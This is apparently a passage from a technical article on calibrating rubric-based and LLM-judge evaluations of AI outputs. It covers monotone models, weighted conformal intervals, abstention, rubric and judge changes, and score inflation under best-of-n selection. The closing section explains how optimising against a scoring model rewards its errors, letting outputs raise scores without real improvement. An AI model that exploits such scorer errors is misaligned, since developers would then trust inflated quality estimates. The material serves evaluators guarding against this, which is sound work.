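Suppose answers with a correctness score of 2 and a clarity score of 3, written (2, 3), have an average rating of 2.1, and answers at (3, 4) have an average of 3.4. The combination (3, 3) is at least as good as (2, 3) and no better than (3, 4), so its average rating must lie between 2.1 and 3.4. The combination (4, 1) is more correct than either of them but less clear, so it cannot be ranked against either, and its average could be anywhere on the scale from 1 to 5.

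The midpoint rule that Kitch and Shah use needs both limits, so if no rated combination is comparable, it uses the lowest and highest fitted values in the data instead. With only these two data points, it would predict 2.75 for both (3, 3) and (4, 1). That prediction can be wrong by at most 0.65 points for (3, 3), but by up to 2.25 for (4, 1). The midpoint alone doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator should also report the limits that follow from monotonicity and the scale.

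### How often two outputs are comparable

These limits are useful only if the data contain comparable outputs. If d features are independent and continuous, output x has a 1 in 2 chance of beating output y on any one feature and a 1 in 2^d chance of beating it on all of them. Output y is equally likely to beat x on all of them, so the probability that the two are comparable is

2 × 2^(−d) = 2^(1−d)

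This is 1 in 4 for three features and 1 in 256 for nine. Real scores are usually coarser and correlated, and both properties make outputs easier to compare:

| Features | Independent and continuous | Independent, four equally common scores | Continuous, normal, all correlations 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 47% | 50% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 12% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 20% |

Coarse scores help because ties don't prevent a comparison. The last column can be derived by treating each feature as the sum of the output's overall quality and an independent part with the same variance, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Output x then beats y on all nine features when the gap in overall quality, with its sign reversed, is smaller than each of the nine gaps in the independent parts. These ten numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so each has a 1/10 chance of being the smallest. Output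 y is equally likely to beat x on all nine features, so the probability that either beats the other is 1/5.

When features are independent, the limits can be almost useless even when they exist. Suppose the true score is the average of nine independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a new output has a value of 0.5 on each. Among 1,000 rated outputs, about two will be worse on every feature and about two better on every feature. These outputs typically set limits of about 0.28 and 0.72, but about 98% of all outputs have true scores in that range.

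More data helps slowly. For n points spread evenly over a d-dimensional hypercube, *On increasing sequences formed by points from a random finite subset* (2025) shows that the longest sequence in which every point is at least as good as the one before grows no faster than n^(1/d). With nine features, doubling that length takes 512 times as many outputs.

Correlation between features helps most with outputs that score high on every feature or low on every feature. Developers most need limits for answers like one with the highest correctness score and the lowest clarity score, but few ratings can provide them. If these are the only two features, the lower limit can come only from other answers with the lowest clarity score, and the upper limit only from other answers with the highest correctness score.

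### Noisy ratings loosen the limits

The limits of 2.1 and 3.4 are exact only if the two averages are exact. Suppose each average comes from four ratings and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7. Each average then has a standard error of 0.35, and allowing for this at the 95% level widens the range for (3, 3) to between 1.4 and 4.1. With 100 ratings per average, the range would be 2.0 to 3.5.

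Taking the highest of many noisy ratings as the lower limit also tends to set the limit too high. If 20 comparable outputs all have a true average of 2.1 and one rating each, the highest rating will be about 3.4 on average, even though the true lower limit is 2.1. Isotonic regression reduces this problem by pooling ratings that violate the order, so it is better to calculate the limits from the fitted function than from the raw ratings. The fitted values are still estimates, so the developer has to allow for their errors too.

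### What each model predicts without data

In the earlier example with four kinds of answers, people gave wrong answers an average rating of 1, correct but unclear answers 2, and correct and clear answers 4. Suppose the training data contain no correct but unclear answers. The models then fit the other three averages perfectly but make different predictions for the missing one:

| Model | Prediction for a correct but unclear answer |
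|---|---|
| Linear or additive | 4 |
| Decision tree | 4 |
| Monotone lattice | Anything from 1 to 4 |
| Isotonic regression with the midpoint rule | 2.5 |
| Gaussian process | 3.0, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.7 |
| Actual average | 2 |

The linear and additive models estimate no effect of clarity among wrong answers and apply the same estimate to correct ones. The tree splits on correctness and needs no split on clarity. In the lattice, the missing table entry affects none of the fitted ratings, so its value depends on the software's starting values or on any smoothing penalty. The Gaussian process in this example has a prior mean and variance of 2, with correlations of 0.6 between answers that differ in one feature and 0.36 between answers that differ in both.

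The models also behave differently when a feature exceeds its highest value in the data. Suppose average ratings are 1.5, 2.25 and 3 for correctness scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the data contain no higher scores. For a score of 5, a linear model continues the slope and predicts 4.5. A tree predicts 3 because scores of 3 and 5 fall into the same leaf. A lattice that clips its inputs at 3 also predicts 3, but one with grid points at 1 and 5 continues the slope. All these predictions satisfy the monotonicity constraint, which allows any rating from 3 to 5.

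As inputs move away from the data, a standard Gaussian process returns to its prior mean and its intervals widen to their original size. If the prior mean is 2.25, an answer much more correct than any in the data can get a lower score than the best answers in the data. The wide interval is appropriate, but the falling prediction violates the requirement that better correctness never lowers the score. To address this, the developer can add virtual observations of the slope beyond the data or use a rising line as the prior mean.

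A model can therefore get the direction of an effect right and its size badly wrong. The additive model in the table is monotone, yet its prediction is two points too high. If 90% of its errors on calibration data are below 0.5 points, split conformal prediction gives an interval from 3.5 to 4.5, which also misses the actual average of 2. A coverage test wouldn't detect this, because the test data would also lack correct but unclear answers.

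### When the mix of outputs changes

The same gaps become more serious when rare outputs become common. In the earlier example of average coverage, the intervals contained 94% of the ratings for ordinary answers but 14% of the ratings for a rare type, which made up 5% of the outputs. If the rare type grows to 30% of the outputs, average coverage falls from 90% to 70%, even though the model and the raters have not changed.

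*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the features while the distribution of outcomes for any given features stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct intervals for such a shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new outputs. With 100 calibration cases, 95 ordinary and 5 rare, a 90% interval for a new output of the rare type works as follows:

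1. Divide each type's share in use by its share in the calibration data. The weight is 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for ordinary cases and 0.30/0.05 = 6 for rare ones.
2. Add up the weights of the calibration cases and the new output, which gives 100 + 6 = 106. Treat the new output's unknown error as infinitely large.
3. Sort the calibration errors and add up their weights, starting with the smallest error, until the sum reaches 90% of the total, or 95.4.
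4. Use the error at that point to set the limits, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

If all five rare cases have larger errors than the 95 ordinary ones, the ordinary cases contribute 70 to the sum and the next four rare cases bring it to 94. That is still too low, so the method must use the largest error. Without weights, it would have used the 91st smallest error, which belongs to an ordinary case.

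This raises average coverage to the target, but the result now depends on a handful of cases. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the 100 cases count as about 43. If only one of the 100 were rare, its weight would be 30. The weights would then have to add up to 117, but those of the calibration cases add up to only 100. The interval would therefore include the whole scale, which at least shows that the developer has too little data.

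Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five features and a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals covered an average of 90.2% of test points without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

Developers rarely know the true weights, but they can estimate them without new human ratings. They train a classifier to distinguish calibration outputs from outputs in use. If the classifier gives an output a probability p of coming from use, that output's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). In the same experiment, logistic regression and random forests both reached 91.0% coverage with estimated weights, though the random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals.

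### Why weighting cannot replace missing ratings

The method requires that every kind of output that occurs in use has some chance of appearing in the calibration data. If correct but unclear answers occur in use but never in the calibration data, their weight is undefined because its denominator is zero. The data contain no errors on such answers to weight more heavily, so the method cannot estimate how wrong the model is on them.

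In about 2% of cases, the random forests in Tibshirani and colleagues' experiment gave an estimated probability of exactly 1 that the case came from use, which made its weight infinite. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical problems. A developer who does the same should record how often the upper limit applies, because those outputs may have no counterpart in the calibration data.

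Weighting also gives little protection to very small groups. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies how far the coverage from a single calibration set can fall below the target. In the main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data but 1% of the cases in use, so its weight is about 21. A worst-case calculation treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. For 95% intervals, Pournaderi reduces this factor to about 5, because the subgroup is smaller than the permitted failure rate of 5%.

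But, as in the earlier example of average coverage, the intervals could still miss every rating in the subgroup. A random calibration set of 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing no member of the subgroup. A developer who cares about such a group has to collect ratings for it deliberately.

Weighting also fails if the relationship between features and ratings changes. A new chatbot's answers may get the same correctness and clarity scores as the old chatbot's but contain more mistakes that the LLM judge misses. People will rate those answers lower, and no weights based on those features can correct the intervals. LLM-Rubric's move from simulated to real users could have caused such a change, and so can training a system to score well. The only direct test is to have people rate a random sample of the new system's outputs.

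### Recognising unfamiliar outputs

Before using a prediction, the evaluator can check whether the data contain similar outputs by looking at the distance between the monotone limits or the distance to the nearest rated outputs. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses the second check to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. The method finds the 20 most similar questions in a labelled dataset and gives a classifier their similarity to the new question, whether the language model answered them correctly, and existing measures of the language model's uncertainty.

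When GPT-4.1 stated its own confidence in its answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 32.5 percentage points. Correcting that confidence with a single fitted number reduced the gap to 18.3 points, and the classifier reduced it to 4.0. Without the uncertainty measures that needed 20 extra answers per question, the classifier's gap was 8.8 points. On real questions typed into Google, the single-number correction was slightly better than the classifier, with a gap of 1.6 points compared with 2.9.

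Mbacke and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same dataset each time, so the results don't show whether it stays calibrated on unfamiliar questions. As with other features, a random forest treats any distance beyond the largest in its training data like that largest distance. So it is safer to set a fixed maximum distance beyond which the evaluator doesn't give a normal prediction.

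The evaluator should also measure distance both between feature scores, which detects unusual combinations, and between the texts themselves, which can detect a new topic or language even when the scores look ordinary. A large distance between texts may be the only warning that the LLM judge's scores no longer mean the same thing.

### When to abstain

An evaluator that abstains passes the output to a person. This makes sense when

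probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of a review

If a mistake is ten times as bad as having to do a review, a person should check any output with more than a 10% chance of a mistake. This rule depends on a calibrated probability, so the evaluator needs a separate check for unfamiliar outputs. Without that check, the additive model that wrongly predicts a rating of 4 would give a narrow interval and never abstain.

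*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention in content moderation, where an LLM decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. A second model estimates whether the LLM is right, using the LLM's answer probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it found the evidence or the platform's rule inconclusive. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of a mistake, so under the decision rule above, a review is worthwhile only if the LLM is more than 64% likely to be wrong.

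For GPT-4o mini on a set of English texts, always trusting the LLM led to 150 mistakes and cost $127, or about $0.85 per mistake. A review therefore cost about $0.54. The paper reports that its method sent 148 cases to human reviewers and cost $38 in total, while the best simple confidence rule sent 331 and cost $132.

However, 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The paper's formula subtracts the cost of every mistake that reviewers catch, although it never added that cost to the total. Counting each cost once gives about $123 for the method and $219 for the simple rule. The method chose cases to review much better than the simple rule did, catching about 100 mistakes with fewer than half as many reviews. But it saved only about $4 compared with never asking a person.

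Bachar and colleagues got some weaker results on a second dataset, which contains videos in 12 languages, and they attribute these to distribution shift. But they appear to have trained a separate model for each dataset, so this comparison doesn't test how well a model detects its own mistakes on unfamiliar material.

### Which outputs to label next

Abstention limits the damage from missing data, but filling the gap takes new ratings. Since 1,000 outputs already allow 499,500 pairwise comparisons, developers have to choose which ones to ask people about. They can sensibly rank combinations by multiplying each one's share of outputs in use by the uncertainty of its prediction. For example, a combination that makes up 5% of outputs and whose predicted rating has limits two points apart should be rated before one that makes up 0.1% and could have any rating.

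This works only if the uncertainty estimate grows outside the support of the data. Gaussian process estimates usually do, but disagreement between several fitted models is less reliable. In the example with no correct but unclear answers, the linear model, the additive model and the tree all predict 4 for such an answer, so their agreement would suggest that more ratings are unnecessary.

If an important combination rarely occurs naturally, the developer can create examples of it by editing existing answers. For instance, the developer could take 50 correct answers, run their steps together to make them unclear, and ask people to rate the results. Edited answers may differ from naturally unclear ones, but even a few dozen ratings would reveal an error as large as the two points in the example.

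Deliberately sampled outputs don't represent ordinary use, so the developer shouldn't calibrate intervals on them as if they did. The developer can instead keep a separate random sample for calibration, or use weighted conformal prediction, which is easier than usual here because the sampling rates are known. If one type of output makes up 5% of ordinary use and half of the calibration set, each output of that type gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and every other output gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

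## When the list of criteria changes

The methods for handling missing combinations assume that the evaluator measures the same features for every output. In practice, the features can change in four ways:

| Change | Learned weights or curves | Monotonicity | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds or drops a criterion | A new criterion has none, and the others may shift | Holds for a fixed list, but adding a criterion can lower a score | Lost until the developer refits the model |
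| Each prompt has its own rubric | Few criteria recur often enough to have their own | Holds within one prompt's rubric | Depends on the mix of rubrics |
| Some outputs lack a score | The model needs a value for "missing" | Needs extra inequalities | Depends on why scores are missing |
| The judge model or its prompt changes, but the feature keeps its name | They now apply to different numbers | Holds for the new scores | Lost, often without warning |

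### Adding or dropping a criterion

Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and an output's score is the share of them that it meets. An output that meets three scores 0.75. If the developer adds a fifth criterion, the score becomes 4/5 = 0.80 if the output meets it and 3/5 = 0.60 if it doesn't, although nobody has edited the output. In general, if the mean of n criterion scores is s and the score on the new criterion is t, the new mean is

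s + (t − s) / (n + 1)

Adding a criterion lowers an output's mean score whenever its score on that criterion is below its previous mean, so even a good score can lower the mean. With a release threshold of 0.7, an output that passed last week could fail today.

Adding criteria never lowers a sum of non-negative scores. In the example, the sum either stays at 3 or rises to 4. But sums over lists of different lengths aren't comparable, since an answer that meets 4 of 10 criteria gets 4, while an answer that meets all 3 of its criteria gets 3.

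Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Shape Constraints for Set Functions*, distinguish between a function that never falls when one item's value rises and a function that never falls when the set gains an item. Common ways of combining non-negative scores differ only in what happens when the list grows:

| Way of combining scores | One score rises | The list gains a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Never falls | Can rise or fall |
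| Sum | Never falls | Never falls |
| Minimum | Never falls | Never rises |
| Maximum | Never falls | Never falls |

Developers normally want a guarantee that the overall score won't fall when the score on one criterion rises. A guarantee that it won't fall when someone adds a criterion would be odd for a measure of quality, because asking another question about an output doesn't improve it. Developers can promise monotonicity for a fixed list of criteria and compare two versions of a system by scoring both with the same list.

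Adding a criterion to a fitted model can also change the existing weights, because criteria overlap. Suppose the developer adds a safety score to the file-recovery formula. In the data, safety rises by 0.4 points for each extra point of correctness when clarity and length stay the same, and least squares gives safety a weight of 0.5. The weight on correctness then falls from 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55, because the old weight included credit for the safety that usually came with correctness.

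Refitting doesn't always require new human ratings. The overall ratings of old outputs remain valid if the raters' instructions haven't changed, so the developer only has to run the safety judge on those outputs. But if nearly all the old outputs were safe, their safety scores vary too little to give a reliable weight, and the developer needs human ratings of unsafe outputs.

Dropping safety and refitting returns the weight on correctness to 0.75. Deleting the safety term without refitting would lower the prediction by 2 points for an output with a safety score of 4. The remaining formula would still be monotone, so a monotonicity check wouldn't reveal the mistake.

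In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) randomly removed one to three criteria from the rubrics in their training data, most of which had at least seven, and retrained a model that chooses between two answers. Its accuracy stayed between 95.23% and 95.70%, compared with 95.65% with the full rubrics. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. However, the model read each rubric as a whole and could adapt during retraining, so the result doesn't show that a developer can delete a criterion from a finished formula.

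### A separate rubric for each prompt

Some evaluators use a different list for every prompt. The list for the file-recovery question might include "warns the user not to save new files to the disk", which would make no sense for a poem. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses science questions whose rubrics have between 6 and 11 criteria, averaging 7.52. The developer can't fit a curve to a criterion that occurs only once, so whoever wrote the rubric, often another language model, sets the weights instead.

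Some of these criteria describe mistakes and have negative weights. Xie and colleagues rewrite each one to reward avoiding the mistake and use the absolute value of its weight, so that meeting a criterion always raises the score. This adds the same constant to every answer's total within a prompt, so the order of the answers stays the same, but it changes comparisons between prompts. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for naming a recovery tool and −2 for recommending a dangerous command. An empty answer originally gets 0, but after the change it gets 2 of 5 possible points, or 0.4 if the developer divides by the total weight. Empty answers therefore score higher on prompts whose rubrics list many mistakes.

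In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a judge to score answers to questions about images. The judge gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and they add up the scores with weights from 1 to 3, without dividing by the total weight. Skipping the division is reasonable because they compare only answers to the same prompt. But they also require the better answer to lead by a set margin, which is easier to reach with a long rubric.

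These formulas don't link a score of 0.75 to a particular human rating. With ratings for a sample of prompts, a developer can fit one non-decreasing curve from the overall score to the rating, which keeps the result monotone within each rubric. The errors may still depend on the number of criteria. If each criterion score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the error in the mean is about 0.12 for 6 criteria and 0.09 for 11. Intervals of the same width for every rubric would then tend to contain too few ratings for short rubrics and too many for long ones.

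The choice of rubric can also change the verdict. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B to choose between two answers and tested it on 300 difficult comparisons. Its accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 62.4% with a randomly chosen one, 74.7% with a high-quality one and 49.3% with a low-quality one. GPT-5 had graded the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the better answer from the worse one, so selection explains some of the gap between high- and low-quality rubrics. The drop below 61% still shows that a bad rubric can be worse than none. A developer who generates a rubric for each new prompt should also generate one for each calibration case, so that the measured errors include the variation between rubrics.

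### Transforming scores before averaging

Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence if a judge spreads its scores more widely on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that answer yes or no to each criterion. The raw score is log P(yes) − log P(no), which is positive when the judge thinks the answer meets the criterion. They define a criterion's gain as

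average score of answers that meet it − average score of answers that don't

A criterion's real influence on the total is its weight multiplied by its gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain was 22 and the standard deviation was about 9.3. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above average therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as one with the same weight whose gain is one standard deviation below.

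Rescaling each criterion so that its gain is 1, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even with the true labels, which a developer normally wouldn't have. Rescaling also leaves more noise in criteria with smaller gains. If a criterion's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 4, dividing by a gain of 20 reduces the noise to 0.2, but dividing by a gain of 4 reduces it only to 1, as large as the rescaled gain. A regression fitted to human ratings would instead tend to give the noisier criterion less influence.

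Their own method limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it splits all the scores of all the candidate answers into a low and a high group, choosing the split that keeps scores closest to their group's median. It then moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. In this invented example, answer P meets two criteria and answer Q meets one, on which the judge is extremely confident:

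| Answer | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Mean of raw scores | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, meets 1 and 2 | 6 | 5 | −8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Q, meets 3 | −5 | −4 | 20 | 3.7 | −1.0 |

The medians are −5 and 6, so clipping reduces the 20 to 6 and raises the −8 to −5, which puts P ahead.

Fan and colleagues compared five transformations on two datasets. PointRubric, which Xie and colleagues built, has six criteria and four answers per prompt. RubricHub-6 has 16 criteria and six answers per prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the averaged scores put every answer in the right order:

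| Transformation | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Yes or no | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| Probability of yes | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| Order of answers only | 65.95 | 13.81 | 84.65 | 38.76 |
| Clipping | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

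The yes-or-no scores do badly partly because they produce many ties, and a tie counts as an error when one answer meets more criteria. The percentages for RubricHub-6 are low because up to 15 pairs must all be in the right order. With clipped scores from Mistral-7B, 86% of the individual pairs were in the right order. Clipped scores beat raw scores by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points, so, leaving aside the yes-or-no scores, changing the judge made more difference than changing the transformation.

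Language models supplied the labels for both datasets. GPT-4o labelled PointRubric, and when Xie and colleagues had 600 of its decisions checked, people agreed with 90.9%, weighted by importance. The correct ranking ordered answers by the number of criteria they met. The study therefore tests how well one model's scores reproduce another model's count, and it can't show whether people would prefer the answers that clipping favours. That count treated all criteria equally, which may be why the importance weights supplied with PointRubric lowered accuracy in four of ten tests and left it unchanged in two.

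Clipping can break monotonicity when the limits depend on the other answers. Suppose three answers are scored on five criteria. The best has four scores of 20 and one of −10, another has three of 8 and two of −10, and the worst has −10 throughout. The limits are −10 and 20, and the best answer's mean is 14. If its −10 rises to 8, the upper limit, which is the median of the high group, falls from 20 to 14. The answer's four scores of 20 are then clipped to 14, and its mean drops to 12.8. The order of the answers doesn't change in this example, but a developer who has promised that a better score never lowers the result would have to fix the limits in advance.

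### Models that accept lists of any length

A set function takes a list of any length and ignores the order of its items. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Set Functions*, build one from two learned parts:

f(x) = ρ( (1/M) × Σₘ φ(xₘ) )

Here M is the number of items, φ is a function that the model applies to each one, and ρ turns the average into a prediction. For a rubric, each item xₘ could contain a criterion's type, its weight, the output's score on it and the length of the list. Because φ is the same for every criterion, the model can handle a criterion that never occurred in training.

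If φ never falls as a criterion's score rises and ρ never falls as the average rises, then raising any criterion's score never lowers the prediction. Cotter and colleagues build φ and ρ from calibrators and lattices, which can guarantee both conditions.

φ can also return several numbers, which the model averages separately. The normalised weighted mean Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight) needs two. For weights of 3, 2 and 1 and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the averages are 4/3 for weight × score and 2 for weight, and ρ divides them to get 0.67. The result falls as the average weight rises, but the scores affect only the numerator, so the result is still monotone in every score.

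The 2019 paper adds a constraint for features that act like weights. As a criterion becomes more important, φ must not rise for failing it or fall for meeting it. Suppose φ is 0.4 for failing a minor criterion and 0.6 for meeting it. For a major criterion, the two values could be 0 and 1, but not 0.5 and 1, because failing the major criterion would then score higher than failing the minor one. In a lattice, this constraint requires only a few more inequalities between table entries.

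The 2018 paper's two main experiments used product reviews and search queries, not rubric scores. In one, models predicted a product's sales from its customer reviews, which numbered between 1 and 55. They were trained on 156 products and tested on 200 in a later period. The simplest constrained model had an average error of 7,502 sales, compared with 8,221 for a linear model of averaged features and 8,323 for an unconstrained neural network with the same overall structure. The neural network had overfitted badly, since its error on the training products was only 562. In the other experiment, with 500,000 search queries, the simplest constrained model and the neural network were equally accurate at 64.3%. The constraint therefore seems most useful when data are scarce, as human ratings of AI outputs usually are.

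In the sales model, the prediction also had to rise with the number of reviews, because popular products get more of them. A developer shouldn't copy this constraint for rubrics, since a longer list of criteria doesn't make the output better.

A set function depends on strong assumptions about unseen criteria. It treats two criteria with the same type, weight and score identically, so the description must contain everything that makes them matter differently to people. The judge's scores must also mean the same for new criteria as for old ones, but the differences in gain make this doubtful. If φ returns only one number, the model is a generalised additive model for any fixed list of criteria, so it can't reproduce some interactions, such as the one in Kitch and Shah's table of nine ratings. If φ returns several numbers, the model can average correctness and style criteria separately and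 use ρ to combine the averages.

A developer can test these assumptions by leaving whole types of criteria out of training and measuring the errors on prompts that use them. Calibration on familiar criteria doesn't test the assumptions. When a new criterion resembles nothing in the data, the evaluator needs a fallback. In a related method for text and categories, Cotter and colleagues replace an unfamiliar combination with smaller familiar parts, and treat its values as missing if no part is familiar.

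### Missing values

A score can be missing because the judge's reply was unreadable, a server failed or the criterion didn't apply. A developer who uses a simple average must either leave the criterion out or count it as failed. If an output meets three of four measured criteria and has no score on a fifth, leaving the fifth out gives 0.75 and counting it as failed gives 0.60, the same gap as when a criterion is added.

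Gupta and colleagues describe two ways for a lattice to learn how to treat missing values. The calibrator can learn one position on the feature's scale to use for all missing values, or the lattice can have separate table entries for them. Suppose wrong answers are rated 1 if unclear and 2 if clear, while correct answers are rated 3 if unclear and 5 if clear. Where the clarity score is missing, wrong answers average 1.8 and correct ones 3.4. To match these averages, the missing value would have to sit 0.8 of the way up the clarity scale for wrong answers but 0.2 for correct ones, so no single position fits both. Separate entries can fit both averages, but they make the table larger. For nine features with two grid points each, allowing one feature to be missing raises the number of entries from 512 to 768, and allowing all nine to be missing raises it to 3⁹ = 19,683.

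A missing value isn't a point on the scale, so monotonicity doesn't determine where it belongs. Gupta and colleagues add inequalities that keep the result for a missing value between the results for the feature's lowest and highest values. With separate entries, the usual inequalities for the other features must also hold among outputs whose clarity score is missing. A missing score can still give a higher result than a measured low score. In the example, a correct answer gets 3.4 when the judge fails and 3 when the judge finds it unclear. A developer who doesn't want to reward failed measurements can treat them as the lowest score. The lattice library for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, lets developers do this by setting a fixed output for missing inputs instead of learning one.

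The value the model learns for a missing score is calibrated only while scores are missing for the same reasons as in the training data. If the judge failed mainly on long, confused answers in that data, the model will have learned a low value for "missing". It will then score good answers too low when a server failure removes scores from good and bad answers alike. Recording the reason as a separate feature helps. The developer should also check coverage separately for outputs with missing scores, as for any other rare type of output.

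### When the judge changes but the name does not

When a developer replaces the judge model or rewrites its prompt, the scores can change even though the feature list stays the same. Suppose a new judge gives every answer a correctness score one point lower. The file-recovery formula then predicts ratings 0.75 points too low. If the errors were previously normally distributed around zero and intervals of ±0.8 points contained 90% of ratings, those intervals now contain only about 54%. The formula remains monotone in the new scores and still ranks outputs correctly, but the error affects anyone who uses the predicted rating itself or compares new scores with old ones.

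In practice, replacing the judge changes some scores more than others. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B, with the same answers, criteria and prompt template, raised the share of correctly ordered prompts from 75% to 85% on one dataset and from 15% to 37% on the other. Improvements this large mean that the new scores often rank the answers differently, and shifting all the scores by the same amount can't change their order. Better scores can still make an existing scoring model worse, because its weights compensate for the old judge's errors.

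The method of reading a score from the model also affects the result, even though a developer might give the feature the same name whichever method they use. Xie and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-1.7B agreed with GPT-4o about whether answers met PointRubric's criteria. Weighted agreement was 51.8% when the model wrote out its verdict, 76.6% when they compared its probabilities of yes and no, and 87.5% when they trained a small classifier on its internal activations.

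The easiest protection is to prevent accidental changes to the criteria. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) convert a rubric once into a fixed checklist and store a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checklist. This doesn't protect against changes to the judge model. As Xie and colleagues point out, reproducing a proprietary judge's scores depends on the provider keeping a fixed version available, whereas a developer can store a small local model permanently.

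Hong and colleagues also fit a correction for each judge from 200 human-scored texts. The next table shows agreement with human essay scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Judge | Judge alone | Fixed checklist and correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.68 |
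| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.72 |

After correction, the four judges are almost interchangeable on these essays. Summaries were harder, with agreement of 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B, so correction can't always make up for a weaker judge. The correction also may not be monotone in the checklist scores. Its last step preserves order, but the regression before it includes squares and products of the scores with unconstrained weights.

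The number of fresh labels needed depends on what has changed. For the uniform shift in the example, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.49 points, so 50 labels would be enough to estimate the shift with a standard error of 0.07. Recalculating conformal intervals takes more labels. With 50 labels, the coverage of 90% intervals varies by about 4 percentage points from one calibration set to another; with 200, it varies by about 2. Estimating new weights for nine overlapping features could take many more.

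The developer can keep the existing scoring model by running both judges on several thousand unlabelled outputs and fitting a non-decreasing curve that converts the new scores to the old scale. Fitting the curve needs no human ratings and preserves monotonicity, but the conversion discards anything the new judge detects that the old one missed. The developer still needs human ratings for a random sample of outputs to check whether the final predictions are calibrated.

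## When outputs are produced to score well

A calibration check on a random sample shows how accurate the scores are for the outputs the system normally writes. Once the developer uses the scores to pick outputs or train the system, the mix of outputs changes, and scores for the new mix tend to be too high.

### Choosing the best of n

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question and people would rate every one of them 3. If the scoring model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of the 16 scores averages 3.88. A developer who picks that answer expects a gain of almost a point, but people would still rate it 3.

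Real candidates differ in quality, so the next table assumes that their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column gives the average number of outputs, out of 1,000 rated outputs of the same kind, that score at least as high as the pick.

| Candidates | Score of the pick | True rating of the pick | Rated outputs scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 500 |
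| 4 | 3.73 | 3.36 | 200 |
| 16 | 4.25 | 3.62 | 59 |
| 256 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

Quality and error vary equally, so half of the apparent gain is real. A regression fitted to human ratings would halve each score's distance from 3, so its prediction for the best of 16 would be 3.62, which is right on average. With 256 candidates, however, the best score is so high that only about four rated outputs can be used to test whether the correction still holds there.

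The correction also assumes that scoring errors are equally large for all answers. Suppose the model scores 16 equally good answers. Eight resemble the training data, and their scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other eight have unusual combinations of features, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. One of the unusual answers will get the highest score about 98% of the time. The model scores unusual answers too low as often as too high, but picking the highest score favors those it scored too high.

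In reinforcement learning, the system writes several answers to each prompt, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the system may write answers unlike any that people have rated.

### What a monotone constraint prevents

A monotone constraint prevents an output from scoring higher by getting worse on one measured feature while the others stay the same. Go and colleagues left their 14 weights unconstrained, and when Flan-T5 scored the features, readability received a weight of −0.12 per standard deviation. Their model therefore gives an answer two standard deviations less readable than another, but otherwise identical, a 56% chance of being preferred. The constraint would remove the incentive to write less readable answers, though it might also remove a useful correction for a shared bias.

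Even with the constraint, an output can score higher on a feature without improving the quality that feature is meant to measure. In the file-recovery formula, a rewrite that raises the correctness score by one point adds 0.75 to the prediction, even if the judge is mistaken and the reply is no more correct than before. If the curve rises strictly, such a change raises the prediction at every level below the top of the scale.

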